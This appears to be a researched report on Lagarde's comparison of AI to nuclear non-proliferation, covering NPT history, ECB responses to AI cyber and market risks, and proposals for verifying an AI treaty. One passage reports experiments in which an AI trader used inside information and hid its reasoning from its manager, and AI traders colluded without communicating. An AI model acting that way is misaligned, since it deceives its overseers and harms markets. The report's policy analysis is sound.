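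Alliances explain some of the restraint. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb, but the United States had promised to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Recent events support this explanation. SIPRI reports that in 2025, several European states, including Germany, showed interest in nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement those with the United States. The treaty text had not changed, but these states were worried about their protection and looked for more of it from other allies.

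Pressure from the superpowers also mattered. In the 1970s and 1980s, Washington made South Korea and Taiwan abandon work on nuclear weapons by threatening to reduce the support their security depended on. Moscow kept its Eastern European allies from acquiring their own weapons. Neither needed a treaty to do this, but the treaty let them present their pressure as enforcement of a common rule.

Cost is a weaker explanation. It may affect how long a programme takes, but it cannot explain which governments want one. The expense and difficulty of making nuclear weapons probably put off countries with no serious enemy. But Pakistan and North Korea both built them while poor, and Canada and Japan could easily have paid for a bomb but never built one.

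Comparing members with non-members is also problematic, because the members' good record partly reflects who chose to join. A government that has no plans for a bomb loses little by signing, while one that wants to keep the option open stays outside, as India, Israel and Pakistan did. South Africa refused to join while it was building weapons, and signed once it had got rid of them. It disarmed more because the Cold War and apartheid were ending than because of anything in the NPT.

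A government that has given up its nuclear weapons needs to convince its neighbours that it has done so. The NPT let South Africa claim a recognised status as a state without nuclear weapons and have inspectors confirm it. Without such a system, countries might keep the option of building weapons simply because they could not tell what their neighbours were doing. The treaty also gives exporters a rule for refusing sales, and gives officials who oppose building a bomb a legal commitment to cite.

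Alliances and pressure probably decided most of the difficult cases, and the treaty made those decisions easier to check and harder to reverse. This was a substantial achievement, but it depended on powerful countries that wanted the system to work and were willing to use their money and influence to support it. Inspections without that support would have been less successful.

### The system in 2026

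The NPT remains in force, with 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The parties hold a review conference about every five years. The latest, in New York in April and May 2026, ended without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. The conference president then sought agreement only on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

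A failed conference does not release any country from the treaty, and most delegations said they still supported it. The disarmament negotiations may be more worrying. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed openly about one another's arsenals, but they worked together to remove specific commitments on their own weapons from the draft. The final version called only for "constructive dialogue". That gives countries that accept inspections every year little of what Article VI promised them in return. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), by the head of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, describes support for the treaty as strong in words and weak in follow-through.

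The superpower agreements are in even worse shape. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Russia offered to respect its limits for another year and, at the review conference, complained that Washington had not taken up the chance to negotiate a replacement. The United States wants talks to include China, but China replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to pass its responsibilities to others. SIPRI puts China's arsenal at about 620 warheads and says it is growing faster than any other. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen since the Cold War because Russia and the United States were dismantling old ones faster than countries deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects the trend to reverse.

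Iran is the hardest current test of safeguards. By June 2025 it had 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to an EU statement published by EEAS. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would probably enrich it further before using it in a weapon. The figure is known because inspectors had been measuring the stock. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance that same month. Iran then told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

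IAEA inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. After a second war began on 28 February 2026, the agency stopped all verification work in Iran for a time, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group that follows the country's nuclear programme. In November the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was, or whether it held nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only facility inspectors had visited in the previous quarter was the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where the enriched uranium is.

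Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling and say inspectors could return at once. Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities again, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Iran is still legally required to accept safeguards. But a country takes a risk by telling inspectors where its nuclear sites are if its enemies may later attack those sites, and other governments will have noticed this risk.

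Supporters of the strikes can argue that bombing achieved what inspections could not, because it destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. But the strikes also led to the loss of reliable information about Iran's enriched uranium, the material that matters most. Whether the attacks delayed an Iranian bomb or made one more likely depends largely on what has happened to that uranium.

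Iran may also use its right to leave the NPT. In September its lawmakers were pushing a bill to withdraw, according to *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026). *Fars* (2026), an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, reports that on 23 November the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said parliament could pass such a law quickly once the country's leadership decided. Iran would then have to give three months' notice, and would become the second country, after North Korea, to announce its withdrawal.

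## Why does a central bank fear AI, and what can it do alone?

Lagarde and her colleagues have described three ways AI could lead to a financial crisis. Attackers could use it to stop payments, investors could lose heavily on AI companies, and many banks could suffer from the same fault because they use the same few suppliers. The evidence for these dangers varies a good deal, and so does the ECB's power to address them.

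### From a software flaw to a bank that cannot pay

The kind of attack the ECB fears would begin with a mistake in a program that many banks use. Until recently, finding and exploiting one took expert knowledge and often weeks or months of trial and error. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, told bankers in Zurich two weeks before Lagarde's speech that this was no longer true (Elderson, 2026, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*). He named three things that Mythos and similar tools seem to do much better than earlier ones.

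AI models find and exploit software flaws faster and in greater numbers. They also combine flaws that look minor separately. For example, one flaw might reveal the names of staff accounts, while another lets any account holder act as an administrator. The models can also study a patch, the correction a software company sends out, and work out which flaw it repairs. A patch therefore protects the banks that install it but helps attackers target those that haven't yet.

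Frontier AI models leave defenders little time to repair software flaws. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that Lagarde also chairs, watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole. According to its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), a software company usually gets 90 days to repair a flaw before the finder makes it public. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but frontier models can do it in minutes or hours.

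Banks test patches before installing them, because a bad patch can cause an outage. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers in many industries, including finance. If urgent patches arrive faster than a bank can test them, it must either leave vulnerabilities open or risk breaking its own systems.

Elderson's example of a successful attack is from 2023, before models had these abilities. Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, hit the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. The bank had plenty of money, but the attack disrupted the settlement of trades in US government bonds. Staff used manual workarounds and reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick.

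Trouble at one bank can spread because banks rely on one another's payments. Suppose Bank A expects €500 million from Bank B in the morning and has promised the same money to Bank C by the afternoon. If an attack shuts down B's systems, A is still owed the money but may not be able to pay C on time. Customers cannot tell whether a bank has stopped paying because its computers are down or because it has run out of money, and some will try to withdraw their deposits. FStech's *ECB orders banks to prepare AI cyber defence plans* summarises the ESRB's scenarios, which include a gradual loss of confidence in smaller banks and coordinated attacks on payment and settlement systems, with misinformation making matters worse.

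IMF officials have similar fears. Georgieva gave the bluntest warning in June, when she said that AI of the Mythos class could be used to destroy the financial system, though the remarks quoted by The Next Web include no estimate of how likely this is. According to an IMF report cited in *Stress test, così il G7 mette alla prova l'AI* (Santucci, 2026), serious cyber incidents could undermine confidence in markets and interrupt critical infrastructure. Caio Ferreira, who works on global markets at the IMF, said that a loss of confidence could itself be a systemic event. If he is right, a crisis could continue after engineers had repaired the original fault.

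There is strong evidence for the early steps of this chain. Lagarde said in October that the latest models had completed all 32 steps of a simulated cyberattack, while models from late 2025 had completed only some of them, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). A simulated network differs from a real bank with security staff on watch, but the rapid improvement is hard to dismiss.

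The final steps have no precedent. Elderson said that cyberattacks had disrupted payments, delayed services and in a few cases caused notable losses, but that none had threatened the survival of a major bank or shaken the whole system. He credited years of investment by banks, which had made attacks on them expensive enough that many criminals chose easier victims. The ECB's statistics can't show whether AI has changed this. Banks reported sharply more cyber incidents up to the end of 2024, but the EU then changed the reporting thresholds, so the 2025 figures aren't comparable.

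AI also helps the defenders. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that software companies and large British financial institutions were already using the latest models to find flaws, and now had many to patch. The ESRB also expects defences to improve, but gradually over the next few years, while attackers benefit sooner. A bank has to close every gap while keeping its services running and obeying its regulators, whereas an attacker needs only one way in and doesn't care if the system crashes. A study the ECB published in November similarly found that attacks become cheaper and faster while protection costs more, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

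If the ESRB is right about the timing, the danger is greatest in the next few years, before banks have rebuilt their systems and learned to use the new tools. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a systemic attack is during that time.

### Falling share prices and the debt behind them

The stock market danger doesn't require AI to be dangerous, or even to work very well. Share prices are more likely to collapse if the models disappoint the people who paid for them, whereas attacks become more likely if the models turn out to be extremely capable.

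A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but usually doesn't force anyone else to find money. But if a company has borrowed to build a data centre and the income does not arrive, its lenders lose too, and they may have borrowed the money themselves. According to Breeden, the Bank of England concluded in April that large technology companies had so far paid for most AI infrastructure from their own cash and by issuing shares, but that borrowing was rising rapidly, in some new and complex ways. The Bank therefore thought that a fall in the price of AI-related assets could do increasing damage.

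By November the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), its twice-yearly survey of dangers to the financial system, raised the same concern. Investors were pricing shares on very ambitious future earnings, and the companies were still adding debt. The ECB also worried about "circular financing". For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI company, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker records $10 billion of sales, but an outsider can't easily tell how many chips the AI company would have bought with money from its own customers.

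A crisis could start with news that businesses are adopting AI more slowly than investors expected. Shares and bonds issued by AI companies would lose value. Investment funds that held both might have to sell other assets to repay investors who wanted their money back, which would push down prices elsewhere. Banks that had lent to those funds would become more cautious, and companies with no connection to AI would pay more for loans. The ECB says optimism about AI has supported markets and growth during this year's energy shock, so a collapse would remove that support when Europe's economy may still need it.

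Lagarde's "one in seven" figure is less alarming than it sounds, because six times out of seven no crisis followed within two years. Il Sole 24 Ore, which reported the figure, does not name the research behind it, so it is unclear which countries and years it covers or what counted as a crisis. How useful the warning is also depends on how often crises happen in ordinary times. If the usual chance over two years were 3%, a rise to about 14% (one in seven) would be a strong signal, but if it were 10%, the signal would be weak.

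The figure also applies only when share prices and private debt rise strongly together, and Lagarde saw no such crisis emerging in June 2026. She was describing the odds if borrowing caught up with share prices.

In November, the ECB said that a fall in AI-related assets would not hit banks hard directly, and that banks had plenty of capital, cash and profits to absorb shocks. It was more worried about investment funds and other non-bank financial firms, since some of them hold more AI-related assets and have close links with banks. The concern is also common outside the ECB. Pablo Hernández de Cos runs the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In *Strengthening foundations for the future*, a speech given eleven days after Lagarde's, Hernández de Cos (2026) listed an abrupt end to the AI investment boom among the main threats to the world economy, together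 with inflation and high public debt.

### The same few models and suppliers

More than 85% of the banks under European supervision use AI in some form, by Elderson's figures. Most of these rely on the same small group of suppliers. If each had built its own system, their mistakes would probably differ and partly cancel out. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, set out the ECB's concern in a letter of 25 June to Fabio De Masi, a member of the European Parliament (Buch, 2026). She wrote that AI could amplify existing weaknesses if many institutions used the same models, data, cloud services or outside providers, because one failure could then affect many firms at once.

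She added that a provider might become "too big to fail". The phrase usually describes a bank so important that the government has to rescue it, and whose managers take more risks because they know this. An AI or cloud company that half the banking system depended on could be in a similar position, but bank supervisors would have less control over it.

The CrowdStrike crash shows that one supplier's mistake can stop work in many places at once. The cut-off of Anthropic's two models in June showed that a government can cause a similar interruption on purpose. In her October speech Lagarde described it as an abrupt cut-off for Europe, and said that even after one model had returned, only organisations vetted by the US administration could use the other. She is not known to have named any bank that had to stop a service because of it. Euro area banks did not have access to Mythos, and Fable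 5 had been on the market for only three days. A similar order in a few years might do much more harm if banks had by then handed customer service, fraud checks and software repairs to one supplier's models.

Similar models can also cause trouble when they work as intended. When bad news arrives, some investors usually sell and others buy, because they disagree about what it means. If many of them ask the same model, or models trained on similar data, they may all get advice to sell. Prices then fall further than the news justifies, and the models may respond to the fall by recommending more sales. The ESRB's scientific advisers have warned about this, according to The Brussels Times.

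There is less evidence for this danger than for the dependence on suppliers. In a survey this year, only 5% of asset managers said they let AI make investment recommendations or trades with full or partial autonomy. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she thought this could change quickly. The Bank of England is working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulated markets to find out which features of AI agents make them follow one another. Breeden suggested that regulators might need a switch that limits or stops trading across the whole market if the problem proves serious.

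Lagarde also cited two experiments in her October speech. In one, an AI model playing a trader in a simulation acted on inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. In the other, AI trading programmes in a simulated market learned to collude without communicating. Both experiments are good reasons to supervise AI traders closely, but they are about cheating, which does not necessarily make a market collapse even when it is widespread.

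These dangers could also make each other worse, which seems to have been the point of that speech, *Where AI risks meet*, on the ECB's website. Lagarde gave it on 1 October, when she opened the annual conference of the ESRB (2026) in Frankfurt as its chair. She discussed markets, cyberattacks and geopolitics together, and said AI agents were starting to get more freedom to trade and to look for weaknesses in the systems that trading depends on. In a hypothetical case, attackers disable a cloud provider, AI traders at many firms react to the news by selling, and an export order prevents European banks from using the best model to find out what went wrong. Each part has some basis in events or experiments, but nobody has seen them happen together.

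### What the ECB has told banks to do

The ECB had begun to act before Lagarde spoke in Venice. On 26 May it brought supervised banks together to discuss what the newest models meant for them. A week later Elderson announced that the ECB would send a "dear CEO letter", which supervisors commonly use to tell all banks the same thing. Reuters' *ECB to ask banks for targeted measures to counter AI risk* reported the plan that day, two weeks before Lagarde mentioned the letter in Venice.

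Buch signed the letter, and the ECB published it on 7 July. In it, Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, told chief executives that faster attacks were a lasting change and did not come from any single tool. She did not think the risks were entirely new, but AI greatly increased their speed and scale. Each bank had until 31 October to submit a plan with named responsibilities, resources and deadlines. The plan had to cover several kinds of work:

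- Protect whatever an outsider can reach first, such as websites and remote connections, including the parts that use other companies' software or open-source code.
- Install patches faster and in larger numbers, with enough staff to do it and a procedure for emergencies.
- Watch more closely for intruders, with the help of AI tools where the bank has checked that they are safe and people oversee them.
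- Find out whether suppliers are ready for the same pace, since the bank remains fully accountable for services it buys from others.
- Replace old technology that nobody supports any more, or protect it in other ways.
- Practise recovering from fast, large attacks and from the loss of a cloud service, and share information with other banks.

Much of this is ordinary good practice, and an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), already required banks to manage such risks. In her letter, Buch mainly told them to do it sooner. She also wanted banks to assume that attackers would get through their outer defences. She wanted them to divide their networks into sections, so that an intruder in one can't move freely into the rest, and to keep checking the identity of users already inside.

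All this takes staff, and banks have a limited number. To free some of them, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and said it might also adjust some inspections. Elderson acknowledged that large banks can afford the work more easily than small ones, though he thought current profits gave the industry a good opportunity to pay for it. The ESRB pointed out that the weakest bank may affect everyone else.

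Supervisors are to discuss each plan with the bank concerned, compare the plans across the industry and share their conclusions. The ECB's leaders still seemed worried after the plans arrived. On 16 November its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, told a conference in Frankfurt that AI models' rapid progress in cyberattacks posed systemic risks, according to trend's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026). Four days later Lagarde said that such attacks might be the greatest immediate challenge in finance.

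### The test of 109 banks

The Next Web reported that the ECB had already put 109 banks through a severe "AI-powered" cyberattack scenario. This almost certainly misdescribes the ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test, which Elderson says covered 109 banks. He said the banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the weaknesses it found, which fits press reports that they had addressed "most" of them. In July, The Edge Singapore described the same exercise as a severe cyberattack scenario, without mentioning AI.

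Buch's letters support the same conclusion. Both mention the 2024 stress test and no later one. In her letter to De Masi, she also says that the ECB encourages banks to look for gaps by trying out a scenario based on AI-driven threats, prepared by an EU group that coordinates the response to major cyber incidents. This would be an odd recommendation if all the large banks had just completed such a test.

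The 2024 scenario assumed that an attack had got past a bank's defences and badly damaged the databases of its main systems. The ECB wanted to know how the bank would respond and recover. All 109 banks answered questions and supplied documents. Twenty-eight of them also had to carry out an actual recovery of their systems and receive a visit from supervisors. The ECB concluded that banks had suitable plans for responding to severe incidents, but that some needed to improve.

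These results are still useful, because a bank has to restore its data in much the same way whether a person or an AI model planned the attack. But the test took place about two years before Anthropic released Mythos, and it did not show whether banks could install patches quickly enough to keep such a model out. It also covered only each bank's own recovery, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if twenty banks needed help in the same week. Breeden thinks authorities should now treat such simultaneous disruption as more likely and improve their tests for it. More than a quarter of the weaknesses from 2024 were still unresolved in June 2026. Lagarde could fairly say that the ECB had prepared banks for a serious cyberattack, but not that it had tested them against the kind of AI she was warning about.

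### Warnings and exercises outside the ECB

Other institutions have mostly responded with guidance and talks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the main economies, has called for stronger safeguards. On 10 June it published draft "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI and invited comments. These practices may prevent banks from using AI carelessly, but they do not stop criminals from using it skilfully.

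The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, discussed AI at their summit in Évian on the day Lagarde spoke in Venice. They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss its opportunities and risks further, including in the financial sector. They also asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information and identify best practices. The passage containing these requests, which Breeden quotes in a note to her speech, does not mention limits on AI models.

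In October the ministers and governors discussed a more practical idea at a meeting in Bangkok, which was to simulate AI attacks on their own financial systems, according to Santucci, who cites the Financial Times. The exercises would be "theoretical", which probably means that officials would work through an invented attack on paper. Banks might take part. The ministers had not yet decided when or how to hold the exercises.

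An exercise of this kind can show whether a central bank knows whom to call in an emergency and whether two governments would give the public contradictory advice, but it cannot make an attack less likely. It would also be less useful without senior American officials, because most of the leading AI developers are in the United States. Scott Bessent, who had led Washington's response to Mythos, sent an undersecretary to Bangkok instead of attending himself. Italy's finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, complained about his absence and said the United States was playing a game of isolation.

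### Where the ECB's powers stop

The ECB can order a bank to repair its systems, make it hold more capital and penalise it if it refuses. It can also lend to a healthy bank that has run short of cash, which is how central banks usually stop a panic. These are strong powers against the sort of crisis Lagarde dealt with as a finance minister, when banks had made bad loans and nobody knew which could survive.

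These tools are less useful against a cyberattack. Extra capital covers a bank's losses but does not restore its records, and a loan does not help much if the bank cannot tell whom it owes. Buch told De Masi that the European authorities responsible for the stability of the whole banking system had reviewed their existing tools and decided they were not the best answer to cyber risk. Elderson likewise said that a bank with ample capital and cash might still be unable to operate.

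The ECB cannot regulate the companies that build the models or the American stock market. The EU has more power over AI developers. Its AI Act applies to many foreign companies that offer models in Europe and sets stricter rules for the most capable models. But the European Commission, not the ECB, enforces those rules, and they offer little protection against an attacker who uses a model outside Europe. They also cannot oblige Washington to let an American company keep serving European customers. DORA lets European authorities oversee banks' most important technology suppliers, such as cloud companies, but it does not let them decide who may have a dangerous model.

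The ECB can strengthen the banks, but only other governments and the developers can reduce the threat at its source, so it would make sense for Lagarde to want an international agreement. This is an inference, because in the reported parts of her Venice speech she did not cite the limits of her powers as a reason for the nuclear comparison. She did call for global cooperation on 1 October, after quoting Stephen Hawking on the race between the power of technology and the wisdom to use it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde’dan yapay zeka uyarısı*. The Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, came closer to the argument in Bangkok, where he said international cooperation was essential when a few countries owned the technology and the whole world could be its victim.

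The limits of the ECB's powers explain why Lagarde would want cooperation, but they explain less well why she would choose non-proliferation as the model. Eight days after her speech, Buch wrote that the ECB supported work by the G7's cyber experts and the FSB on a joint global framework for developing and using AI responsibly, but she did not mention stopping its spread. In a warning dated the same day as Buch's letter, the ESRB asked for measures to give the EU access to new frontier models. It objected to limiting access to certain countries or types of institution, because this would help to fragment the EU's single market in finance. When the ESRB published the warning in July, it also called on the EU to build up its own AI capacity and expertise. Strict non-proliferation would work against both aims.

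A central bank could still have good reason to want controls if they gave banks more time to prepare. The ESRB expects that attackers will eventually get models as capable as those now restricted, through theft, leaks, open release or their own work. Breeden says that freely available models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and banks need years to replace old systems. If governments could extend that lag to two or three years, many more banks would be ready when attackers caught up. Non-proliferation would then be temporary, and its success would depend on what banks did in the meantime.

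It would also depend on who joined. In November Lagarde said that attackers were often anonymous and hard to track, and that much of their money came from "toxic states" with an interest in disrupting the world, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ECB's Lagarde* (2026). Those states would have the least reason to sign an agreement or keep one. American prosecutors blame North Korean hackers for stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, thirteen years after North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT.

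## What would an AI version have to control, and could anyone check?

Lagarde is not known to have described how an AI agreement would work, so testing her comparison means using other people's designs. Researchers have drafted several, mainly because they fear AI that escapes human control or helps somebody build weapons of mass destruction. Governments could try to control the chips that supply computing power, the large training runs that produce new models, the weights of finished models, or dangerous capabilities such as exploiting software flaws. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium because every bomb needs at least one of them, both are hard to make in secret, and laboratories can measure them. Nothing in AI has all three advantages, though chips come closest.

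### Chips

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares AI chips with nuclear material because a bomb and a large language model both depend on physical inputs that few actors can get in quantity. Centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, may be a better match. Like chips, they are equipment that lasts for years and can do either harmless or dangerous work.

Cloud companies and AI developers hold most of the chips, and only a few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An agency could therefore record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*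 (2023) sketches such a system, in which every advanced chip has a unique identifier and governments keep an international organisation informed of its location.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch had matched only 15% of all the chips to specific buildings, though it had looked only for large sites. Governments could find out more by requiring owners to declare their chips, but owners with something to hide would not declare them all.

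### Large training runs

A training run resembles a uranium enrichment campaign, in which a plant runs its centrifuges for months to make the uranium more useful or more dangerous. A few developers carry out the largest runs, in data centres they own or rent. The natural unit for measuring a run is the operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to decide which models fall under its stricter rules. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that European regulators rely on developers to report the figure themselves.

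A simple formula gives the number of chips a run needs:

N = C / (p × u × t)

C is the total number of operations, p is a chip's peak number of operations per second, u is the share of that peak it achieves in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 design, has a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that peak, it completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, therefore needs about 32,000 of these chips.

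According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips, and analysts recognise them mainly by their cooling equipment.

Inspection gets harder as programmers find better ways to train models, because fewer chips are needed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three every year. After one year, the same ability would take about 10,700 chips, close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find. After two years it would take about 3,600, and after three about 1,200. Faster chips reduce the number further, and so do longer training runs, since a run that lasts twice as long needs half as many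 chips.

Inspectors can keep using 8 kg as the significant quantity of plutonium because the physics of a chain reaction doesn't change, although skilled designers can make a bomb with less than beginners need. To keep watch for the same AI ability, an agreement would have to cut its threshold by two-thirds every year, and each cut would bring more companies and universities under inspection. Errors in the chip count would also matter more as the threshold fell. If inspectors lost track of 1% of the world's 20.2 million chips, the missing ones would be enough for six runs of 32,000 chips today and, in two years, more than fifty runs that produce the same ability.

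Developers can also improve a model after its main training run by training it further for a particular task or letting it do more computing each time it answers a question. Ansari lists both among the ways to gain ability without crossing a training threshold. A limit on operations therefore works best as an early warning that somebody is building a leading model, and is less useful for predicting what the model will eventually be able to do.

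### Model weights

A model's weights are like plutonium already separated from used fuel, because whoever gets them can skip the slow, expensive work of producing them. Developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers or those of cloud companies. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

An inspector could identify a model's weights by their digital fingerprint and record where the developer keeps them. This would be of limited use, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, whereas the next stocktaking should reveal a theft of plutonium. The only strong protection is to prevent the first unauthorised copy, so controlling weights depends more on computer security than on accounting.

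Many developers give their weights away for good reasons, since anyone can then study the model, adapt it and run it without depending on a foreign supplier. But developers cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards from their own. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that powerful models on local hardware have made it impossible to detect misuse or verify what people do with them. This is slightly overstated, because running a very large model for many users still takes a lot of chips. However, a small group of attackers needs far fewer than the original developer did.

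The company that develops a model decides whether to release its weights. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that such decisions can directly affect the risk to global security, and that AI laboratories can change that risk faster than governments can write rules. An agreement on weights would therefore have to bind companies through the laws of the countries where they operate.

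### Dangerous capabilities

Governments could also regulate models based on what they can do, regardless of how developers built them. They might restrict any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. Such a model is the counterpart of the finished bomb, and this kind of rule would come closest to addressing Lagarde's worry about attackers. Only the leading developers have a new capability at first, but others get it as they catch up.

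Inspectors can test for capabilities even though they can't count them, for example by giving a model a simulated network to attack. The developer might not have to hand over its secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using hardware that lets two parties combine private information without showing it to each other.

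The tests themselves are a weak point, because a model that fails to break in might succeed for a more skilled user with different instructions or tools. Even when a model does break in, the test doesn't reveal what its owner plans to do with it. The level of uranium enrichment is a good clue to a government's purpose, because ordinary power stations need only a few per cent of uranium-235 and a government that goes far beyond that needs another reason. AI has no similar number, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that it has nothing like the sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programmes.

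### What the inspectors would do

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear specialists Panda and James McKeon complain that AI researchers often blur two kinds of checking. IAEA inspectors check that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while arms-control inspectors check that rival states respect limits they have agreed with each other. Without a clear civilian category, AI inspectors would have trouble doing the IAEA's job. They might do better at checking agreed limits, such as a maximum size for training runs.

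Baker and colleagues divide this work into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the activities a developer declares happened as described and were allowed. They also have to confirm that the developer left nothing out, which could be extra work in a known data centre or an entire data centre they don't know about. A developer that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easier to evade, so excellent checks at known sites are of little use if nobody is looking for secret ones.

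One proposal has six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as electricity use. The others are protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Each layer, once fully developed, should provide meaningful evidence without the others. Whistleblowing and interviews could start with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical layers will probably remain possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress.

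Scher and colleagues have drafted a full agreement, led by the United States and China. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until that is safe. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

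By the earlier formula, 16 such chips would reach the lower threshold in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the upper one. Small groups could therefore do little harm unless training methods improved, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into better algorithms. Under the NPT, by contrast, countries with civilian nuclear technology promise to share it.

Ansari rated 20 possible mechanisms by readiness, and Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, did the same for checks on exported chips. The main ones, along with Baker and colleagues' network taps, compare as follows.

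| Method | What it could show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on buyers and shipping papers | Who was supposed to get the chips | In use for exports |
| Visits to data centres | Whether the chips are there | In use for exports |
| International chip registry | How many chips exist and who has them | Feasible soon, none in force |
| Timing of signals | Roughly where a chip is | Feasible within about a year |
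| Power monitoring | How hard a site is working | Available, but cannot identify AI training alone |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has done | Research |
| Network taps | What data the chips exchange | Research |
| Rerunning part of a declared job | Whether the declared training took place | Research |

Signal timing uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends a coded message that only one particular chip can correctly reply to, and measures how long the reply takes. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km and cannot be in Beijing. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The method can't locate a chip that is switched off or in a warehouse.

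During a declared training run, a developer would save copies of the weights at intervals and record which data it used in between. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training on a computer both sides trusted, and see whether they got the same weights. They would also compare the total computation declared with what the site's chips could have done. If the chips had been busy enough to do 100 units of work and the developer had declared 70, it would have to account for the other 30, much as a nuclear plant has to account for missing material. Small undeclared jobs could still go unnoticed if they fell within the margin of error.

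Researchers are working on the measurements this would need. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to check a chip's declared work from the electric current it draws, using measurements from an Nvidia H200. A technique that works on one chip in a laboratory may not work on thousands in a data centre whose owner wants to mislead the inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world, so inspectors could compare the record with the declaration. It does not cover how to find undeclared chips.

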